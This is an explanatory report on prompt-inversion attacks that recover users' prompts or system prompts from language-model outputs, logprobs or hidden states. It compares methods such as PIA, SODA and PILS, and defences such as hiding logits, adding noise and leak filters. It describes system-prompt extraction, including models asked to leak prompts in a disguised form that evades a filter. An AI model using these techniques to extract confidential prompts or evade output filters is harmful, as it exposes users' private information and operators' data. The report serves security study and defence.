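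If someone posts a chatbot's advice on adjusting insulin before an operation, a reader can infer without an inverter that the person who asked probably has diabetes, or looks after someone who does, and that surgery is planned. If the prompt also named the hospital but the advice didn't, an inverter could only produce a likely guess. Anyone sharing a reply should therefore consider what its subject implies, as well as check it for names and numbers.

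### Sharing a model with strangers

Collaborative inference exposes far more. In systems such as PETALS, from Hugging Face and Yandex Research, volunteers pool their graphics processors to run an open model too large for any one of them. Each participant computes a few consecutive layers and passes the hidden states to the next.

The user normally runs the first layers, so the other participants never receive the prompt as text. But Qu and colleagues showed that a participant who follows the rules and records the incoming hidden states can reconstruct most of the prompt. They used PIA, their search method, on airline reviews that four simulated participants processed with Llama-65B.

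| Attacker's position | Layers already computed | Tokens recovered | Names and other key terms recovered whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 20 | 92% | 75% |
| Third | 40 | 90% | 69% |
| Fourth | 60 | 88% | 66% |

The last column matters most for privacy. PIA recovered two thirds of the names and key terms without any wrong tokens, even after 60 layers of computation. L2T, the logprob inverter, recovered about 6% in the same test. PIA does so well mainly because it can check each token against that token's hidden state.

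PIA also recovered more than 90% of tokens from medical records and from summaries of human rights cases. In three tests where users had customized the model with extra weights that the attacker couldn't see in full, it recovered 85% to 90% of tokens by estimating the missing weights along with the prompt.

All the experiments were simulations. Qu and colleagues warned the developers of PETALS and a similar project, LocalAI, before publishing. The attack doesn't apply to a commercial chatbot that runs entirely on its provider's computers, since the provider already has the prompt.

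### Hiding the logits

The simplest defence against inverters that use logprobs is to stop returning them. If an API returns only the top few, removing logit bias also prevents attackers from using it to recover the rest. Nazir and colleagues acknowledge that this would stop PILS but make the API less useful. Developers use logit bias, for example, to ban particular words or restrict a model to a short list of answers.

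Returning only the top k logprobs is a compromise that protects against some attacks much better than others. L2T performed much worse when it had only the 1,000 most probable tokens. Skapars and colleagues found that SODA needs far fewer on random prompts of at most three tokens. The table gives the share of these prompts that SODA recovered exactly.

| Logits available at each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens |
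|---|---|---|
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| Top 10 | 34.7% | 86.2% |
| Top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% |
| None | 0.7% | 9.1% |

Returning only ten logits per token seems to protect the prompt well when the reply is one token long but poorly when it is ten, because each additional token supplies another ten logits. Real replies are even longer. A company that wants to protect prompts from this kind of search would have to return no logits at all, though the search also needs the model's weights.

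Hiding logits doesn't stop methods that use text. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone at a temperature of zero. Output2prompt has since shown that text is enough to recover a good deal of a prompt. A temperature of zero prevents an attacker from getting varied replies to the same question, but an attacker who wants a system prompt can ask different questions.

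Changing the temperature offers little protection. Morris and colleagues found that L2T did best at a temperature of 1. But temperature divides all the gaps between logits by the same number, so an attacker who has the logprobs and knows the setting can multiply them back. For attacks on text, Ye and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowered Inv²A's BLEU score only from 35.4 to 30.1. More varied replies can even help an attacker who collects many of them, as they helped output2prompt.

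### Training, filters and noise

Developers can also train models not to repeat their instructions. Nazir and colleagues tested PILS on the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 32 generation steps. It exactly recovered 45% of ordinary prompts from Llama 2 and 33% from Llama 3. For programming requests, it recovered 57% and 22%. Nazir and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training explains the difference. But the two models also differ in other ways, including their vocabularies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Nazir and colleagues advise companies not to rely on training alone.

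A filter can block replies that leak the system prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito simulated a service that returned nothing whenever a reply shared five words in a row with the system prompt. This cut the success rate of their ordinary requests to zero on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Vicuna. They then asked models to write the prompt in a disguised form that the filter wouldn't recognize. The weakest model they tried, Alpaca-7B, couldn't follow these requests and leaked almost nothing, while the strongest, Llama 2 Chat 70B, revealed nearly all of the prompt in 72% of cases. Better models may therefore be harder to protect this way. A strict filter could also block honest replies that happen to share a phrase with the system prompt.

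For collaborative inference, the obvious defence is to add random noise to the hidden states before passing them on. Qu and colleagues measured how much this damaged the model's writing using perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. PIA still recovered 88% of tokens with a small amount of noise and 80% with ten times as much. The larger amount raised perplexity to 14.2, which they describe as a severe loss of quality. Rounding the hidden states to 8 bits hardly helped. Rounding them to 4 bits made recovery much harder but raised perplexity to 28.3.

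Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, would hide the prompt properly, but Qu and colleagues consider it far too slow for a large language model. Until that changes, someone with confidential text would be safer using a smaller model on their own computer.

Ye and colleagues added noise to the model's first layer. This hindered Inv²A more than changing the temperature did, but the setting that best balanced protection and reply quality lowered the BLEU score of the model's ordinary replies by about 8%. They conclude that common defences offer limited protection. Bell found a similar trade-off when adding noise to single hidden states.

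Hiding outputs also makes it harder for outsiders to check models. A company can keep logits for its own investigations while withholding them from everyone else, so independent auditors lose more than the company does. Stored logits also need protecting. Skapars and colleagues recommend that agreements about user data cover them explicitly, which makes sense because logits can be enough to reconstruct a short prompt whose text the company has deleted.

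### Does a secret belong in a prompt?

Many researchers treat system prompts as property worth defending. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito note that in many products the prompt is the main thing the company adds to somebody else's model, and that people buy and sell prompts online. Ye and colleagues call for stronger defences for the same reason.

Security guidance assumes that the prompt will leak. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, says that developers should not consider a system prompt secret or use it as a security control. The prompt should not contain passwords or database connection details. Suppose a shop's chatbot is told to approve refunds above £100 only for managers. A customer who learns of the rule might claim to be a manager, so the shop needs separate software to check who they are.

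OWASP's advice is clearly right for passwords and access rules, since a safe alternative exists and a single leak can do lasting harm. A company that wants to protect the wording of its prompt has a weaker but reasonable case for filters and other obstacles. These may delay a competitor, though a competitor may need only a paraphrase of the prompt to make a rough copy of the app.

The advice is much harder for users to follow. Zhang and colleagues tell them never to put confidential information in prompts that produce public outputs. This is sensible when someone plans to post the reply, but a person asking about an illness or a legal dispute has to describe it to get a useful answer. That person's privacy depends mostly on who runs the model and what the operator stores, because the operator receives the prompt itself.

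## Do these methods work on large current models?

Most tests of prompt inversion have used target models with 33 million to 13 billion parameters and prompts of fewer than about 64 tokens. The main exception in model size is PIA, which recovered prompts from a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, but it had access to the hidden state of every prompt token. Researchers have also tried text-based methods on closed models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

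Skapars et al., Nazir et al. and Suhail et al. didn't test any of the leading models of 2026 as targets. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, for example, is more than 200 times as large as the largest model in the SODA experiments. Any answer for models of that size has to be extrapolated from results on much smaller ones.

### Length, vocabulary and size

Skapars and colleagues ran SODA, their gradient search, on five models. SODA used each model's weights and all the logits for one output token, and ran for up to 100,000 steps per prompt. The table shows the share of random prompts that SODA recovered exactly.

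| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Prompt length affects recovery most. SODA recovered at least 93% of three-token prompts from every model tested, but almost no ten-token prompts except from the smallest model.

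Skapars and colleagues conclude that prompt length and vocabulary size matter more than the number of parameters. The GPT-2 results support this, since SODA did about equally well on two versions, one nearly 18 times as large as the other. The Qwen results don't, because SODA did clearly worse on the larger model for prompts of four or more tokens, though it did at least as well on shorter ones. At six tokens, it recovered 35% of prompts from the smaller model and 14% from the larger one.

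The difference between the Qwen models may partly reflect how the researchers tuned SODA. They chose settings separately for each model, mostly in trials of only 1,000 steps, and used a learning rate ten times higher for the larger Qwen than for the smaller. With only two pairs of models, it is hard to say whether size itself is an obstacle.

The Qwen results are also limited evidence about the effect of vocabulary size, because something else about Qwen, such as its design or training, probably makes it harder to invert. Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's, so there are about 250 times as many possible five-token prompts. That is about as many as GPT-2 would have for prompts of five and a half tokens. SODA recovered 94% of five-token prompts and 76% of six-token prompts from GPT-2 Small. If only the number of possible prompts mattered, it should have recovered roughly 85%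 of five-token prompts from each Qwen model, but it recovered 67% from one and 42% from the other.

These were random prompts, and SODA does better on ordinary language. But Skapars and colleagues measured that advantage only on TinyStories-33M, so nobody knows how large it would be on a 3-billion-parameter model. They also haven't tested SODA on mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A small change in the input can switch a token to a different sub-network, and the gradient doesn't capture that jump, so the search might become less reliable.

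Trained inverters seem less sensitive to the target's size, perhaps because they use only its output. L2T's accuracy, for example, hardly changed across the four sizes of GPT-2, though even the largest is small by current standards.

### The cost of searching and training

A full search of 100,000 steps took Skapars and colleagues about 24.7 minutes per prompt on Qwen-2.5-3B. They call this a worst case, because a successful search stops early and better use of the hardware would save time. However, this is only about 15 milliseconds per step, half the time they report for the much smaller GPT-2 Small on a different graphics card. The figure is therefore probably an average over many prompts searched for at once, and a single prompt could take longer.

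SODA needs a separate search for each prompt length, so trying every length from one to ten tokens would take up to about four hours per prompt, and going up to 30 would take at least 12. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, searching each length would take nearly ten hours on a 70-billion-parameter model. Most of that time would be wasted, since SODA already fails on 97% of seven-token prompts for the 3-billion-parameter model.

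Running a trained inverter takes little compute, but somebody first has to collect its training data. Nazir and colleagues could do this for PILS, their logprob inverter, because they ran the target models themselves. Collecting the same data through the GPT-3.5 Turbo API, at about 1,150 queries per step, would take about 37 billion queries for 2 million prompts with 16 steps each. An attacker would have to use far fewer prompts or train on a similar open model.

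Text is much easier to collect. Output2prompt, the text inverter, needed fewer than 2 million replies for training. For PTP, the reverse model of Suhail and colleagues, a target model with a 200,000-token vocabulary would have to generate about 51 million tokens on each pass.

PTP's data may also be hard to collect from a closed chat model. Suhail and colleagues gave Qwen a single token and let it continue the text, but a chat API normally treats its input as a message to answer. They also needed the target's tokenizer to recover the exact tokens, though not the general meaning.

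Training data costs more to collect from models that reason before they answer. Anthropic charges customers for every token of Claude's reasoning, even when the API doesn't return it, according to its developer guide *Thinking*. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 256-token reply, the training data costs about five times as much as it would without the reasoning.

### Are chat models harder to invert?

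Nearly everyone now uses chat models, which companies train further after the initial training on text. Studies disagree on whether the further training makes inversion harder. The table shows the share of prompts that PILS recovered exactly when Nazir and colleagues trained it on 16 output steps and tested it on 32.

| Target model | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
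| Llama 2 7B (base) | 51.2% | 48.1% | 35.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

Nazir and colleagues argue that chat models are inherently harder to invert because their training discourages them from repeating the prompt word for word. Most of their results support this, but Llama 2 Chat was easier to invert than the base model on programming requests. When PILS had only 16 steps, the chat model was harder on these requests too, at 23% against 35% for the base model, probably because the chat model opens with a stock phrase before it restates the task.

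Suhail and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-0.6B. PTP's guesses had an average BLEU score of 63 for the chat version and 41 for the base version. They conclude that this further training seems to make inversion easier.

PTP works from text and PILS uses logprobs, but that can't fully explain why their results differ. Text from a chat model usually answers the question, while a base model may wander off the subject, which could make prompts easier to recover from chat text. However, output2prompt also works from text, and it recovered about twice as many prompts from base Llama 2 as from the chat version.

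The training data may matter more. PTP first trains on text that the target model generates from a single token. If the target is a chat model, this text may look more like the questions and answers in the test. One of the sequences that Suhail and colleagues show is a question about the health benefits of chocolate. The prompts also differ, since many in Anthropic HH are likely to get an uninformative refusal.

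Suhail and colleagues may also have given the chat model, Qwen, its prompt as plain text, without the markers that normally show where the user's message ends. When the prompt asked for steps to advertise on Pinterest, Qwen's reply began "Let me know if there are any other steps I could take" before giving the actual answer. That opening reads like the end of the user's message, which suggests the markers were missing. If so, the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

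Chat models vary in how easily they can be inverted. A model that restates the request is easier to invert than one that refuses or goes straight to the answer. The Llama 3 results suggest that newer models may reveal less, but those results come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

### Using an inverter on a different model

An attacker who can't train on a closed model could train an inverter on an open model and hope that it works on the closed one. But the two models usually have different vocabularies, so their logprobs can't be matched directly. Nazir and colleagues developed a way to handle this mismatch for PILS.

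1. They find the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Llama 2 shares 24,184 tokens with Mistral and 13,324 with GPT-4o.
2. They take the new model's logprobs for those tokens, and calculate which hidden state of the original model would come closest to producing them.
3. They use that hidden state to calculate logprobs for the original model, and give these to the inverter.

The method needs more shared tokens than there are numbers in the hidden state (4,096 for Llama 2 7B). All the models the researchers checked met this condition, but the results were poor. The table shows token F1 scores for inverters that they and earlier researchers trained on Llama 2 7B Chat.

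| New target | Inverter | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same model) | PILS | 84.2 | 82.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | PILS | 47.4 | 48.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | L2T | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | PILS | 37.7 | 43.1 | 19.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Output2prompt | 61.0 | 69.9 | 35.9 |

PILS lost almost half its score on a larger model from the same family with the same vocabulary. On Mistral, it did far worse than output2prompt, although it beats output2prompt on the model it was built for. Nazir and colleagues suspect that PILS learns features of one model's logprobs that don't exist in another's. An inverter that uses only text, like output2prompt, can't rely on such features, so it has to learn more general clues.

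PTP also lost much of its accuracy. Its BLEU score fell from 63 on Qwen's replies to 17 on replies from Llama 2 7B Chat. Its cosine similarity fell only from 86 to 84, which is another reason not to rely on that measure.

Suhail and colleagues then gave PTP replies from GPT-4o. They report that exact recovery was much worse, but emphasize that the guesses remained similar in meaning. Their evidence includes BERT F1, which compares words by their embeddings. PTP's guesses scored 82 for GPT-4o and 81 for Qwen, the model it had trained on. Since the much less accurate guesses scored slightly higher, BERT F1 can't show that the method transfers well.

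Their own example is discouraging. The original prompt asked how to contact competitors to learn their pricing strategies, and GPT-4o warned that this could break competition law. PTP returned a question about pricing trends and ways to gain market share. When they gave that question to GPT-4o, it wrote general business advice, and the excerpt they print contains no legal warning.

Output-conditioned search seems to transfer better, since most of the "evil twins" found on Vicuna-7B also worked on GPT-4.

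### What the main APIs return

Skapars and colleagues write that many chatbot APIs and interfaces expose logits or token probabilities, citing documentation from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. This is less common with recent models.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page still lists logit bias and an option to return the logprobs of up to 20 tokens at each position. It warns that support varies by model, especially for newer reasoning models. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got logprobs from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, though some requests to related models caused server errors.

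That route may be closed for OpenAI's stronger models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, developers can turn off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends GPT-6.1 Sol for nearly Astra's performance at a lower cost. If OpenAI still withholds logprobs whenever a model reasons, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't return any.

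Google has also restricted access to logprobs. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers report that logprobs worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 until the API suddenly began rejecting requests for them. One says they had also stopped working on Gemini 2.5, but J_Kvt found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply to J_Kvt didn't mention models after the 3.X series.

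Companies also hide the reasoning itself. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models omit it by default, and some may refuse if asked to include their reasoning in the reply. Developers can't turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. According to Google's Japanese-language developer guide *Gemini が考えています*, Gemini also returns only its final output unless the developer requests a summary of its thoughts.

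These settings give limited help in stealing a system prompt, because a developer who calls an API directly usually wrote the prompt. Customers of the developer's product don't know the prompt, but they normally see only text, even when the API returns more to the developer. An attacker could use the API's logprobs to train an inverter, but would still have only the product's text to run it on.

A screenshot of an open-weight model's reply can reveal information about the probabilities of its words as well as the text. Skapars and colleagues point out that llama.cpp, a popular program for running such models, can colour words according to their probability.

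### Hidden reasoning and random sampling

Skapars and colleagues argue that reasoning, tools and retrieval don't change the problem, because the model still turns input text into output text. This is true in principle, but the search is much harder for an outsider who can't see the intermediate text.

Write x for the prompt, r for the hidden reasoning and y for the visible reply. The probability of the reply is a sum over everything the model might have thought:

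P(y|x) = Σ_r P(r|x) P(y|x, r)

There are too many possible lines of reasoning to add up, so one would have to average over a sample. Suppose the true prompt leads to one line of reasoning 90% of the time and a second the other 10%. The observed reply has a probability of 0.0001 after the common one and 0.02 after the rare one. Its overall probability is then about 0.0021, nearly all of it from the rare one. Someone who samples five times has a 59% chance of missing the rare one, and would then underestimate the probability about twentyfold and might reject the true prompt.

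Hidden reasoning would remain a problem even with access to the logits. SODA runs the model on a candidate prompt followed by the visible reply, and compares the resulting logits with the observed ones. The observed logits also depend on the reasoning between the prompt and the reply, so without that reasoning even the true prompt fails to match, and SODA loses the exact check that makes its answers trustworthy. The search would have to recover the reasoning as well, which may be hundreds of times longer than the prompt.

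Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem doesn't help here either. The hidden state at the end of the reasoning identifies the prompt and the reasoning together, and their algorithm needs the hidden states at every position.

Random sampling causes a smaller problem. SODA's text-only score, where zero is a perfect match, assumes greedy decoding, which Skapars and colleagues acknowledge is uncommon in real products. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.5 and the model draws one with a probability of 0.3, the true prompt's score rises by 0.2. A long reply contains many such draws, so a wrong prompt can easily score better than the right one. One could instead look for the prompt that makes the whole reply most probable, but there would no longer be a score of zero to confirm success.

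Sampling helps methods that compare several replies. OpenAI's API lets a developer request up to 128 replies at once, twice as many as output2prompt needs. OpenAI no longer recommends the seed setting, which was meant to make replies repeatable but never guaranteed that they would be.

### Long prompts, retrieval and tools

Current products often add a lot of text around the user's question. An attacker who wants that question and already knows the system prompt can treat the system prompt as fixed and search only for the rest. The model has to process the fixed part only once, so it needn't make each search step much slower. Recovering a long system prompt is far harder. SODA's longest reported success was 17 tokens, and output2prompt only summarizes long prompts.

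With retrieval, software looks up documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt. A detail in the reply may then come from the user, a document or the model itself. An inverter given only the reply can't easily distinguish these sources, so it might return a question containing facts the user didn't know.

Tools also make it harder to check a guessed prompt. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather in Paris, a weather service returns "20°C, sunny", and Claude passes this on. The question is easy to guess from the reply, but if someone tests the guess on a cold day, the new reply will differ from the original. A method that ranks prompts by comparing replies may then give the correct prompt a low rank.

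A developer who has stored the reasoning, documents and tool results could give them to SODA as fixed text and search only for the user's words. But a record that detailed would probably include the user's words already.
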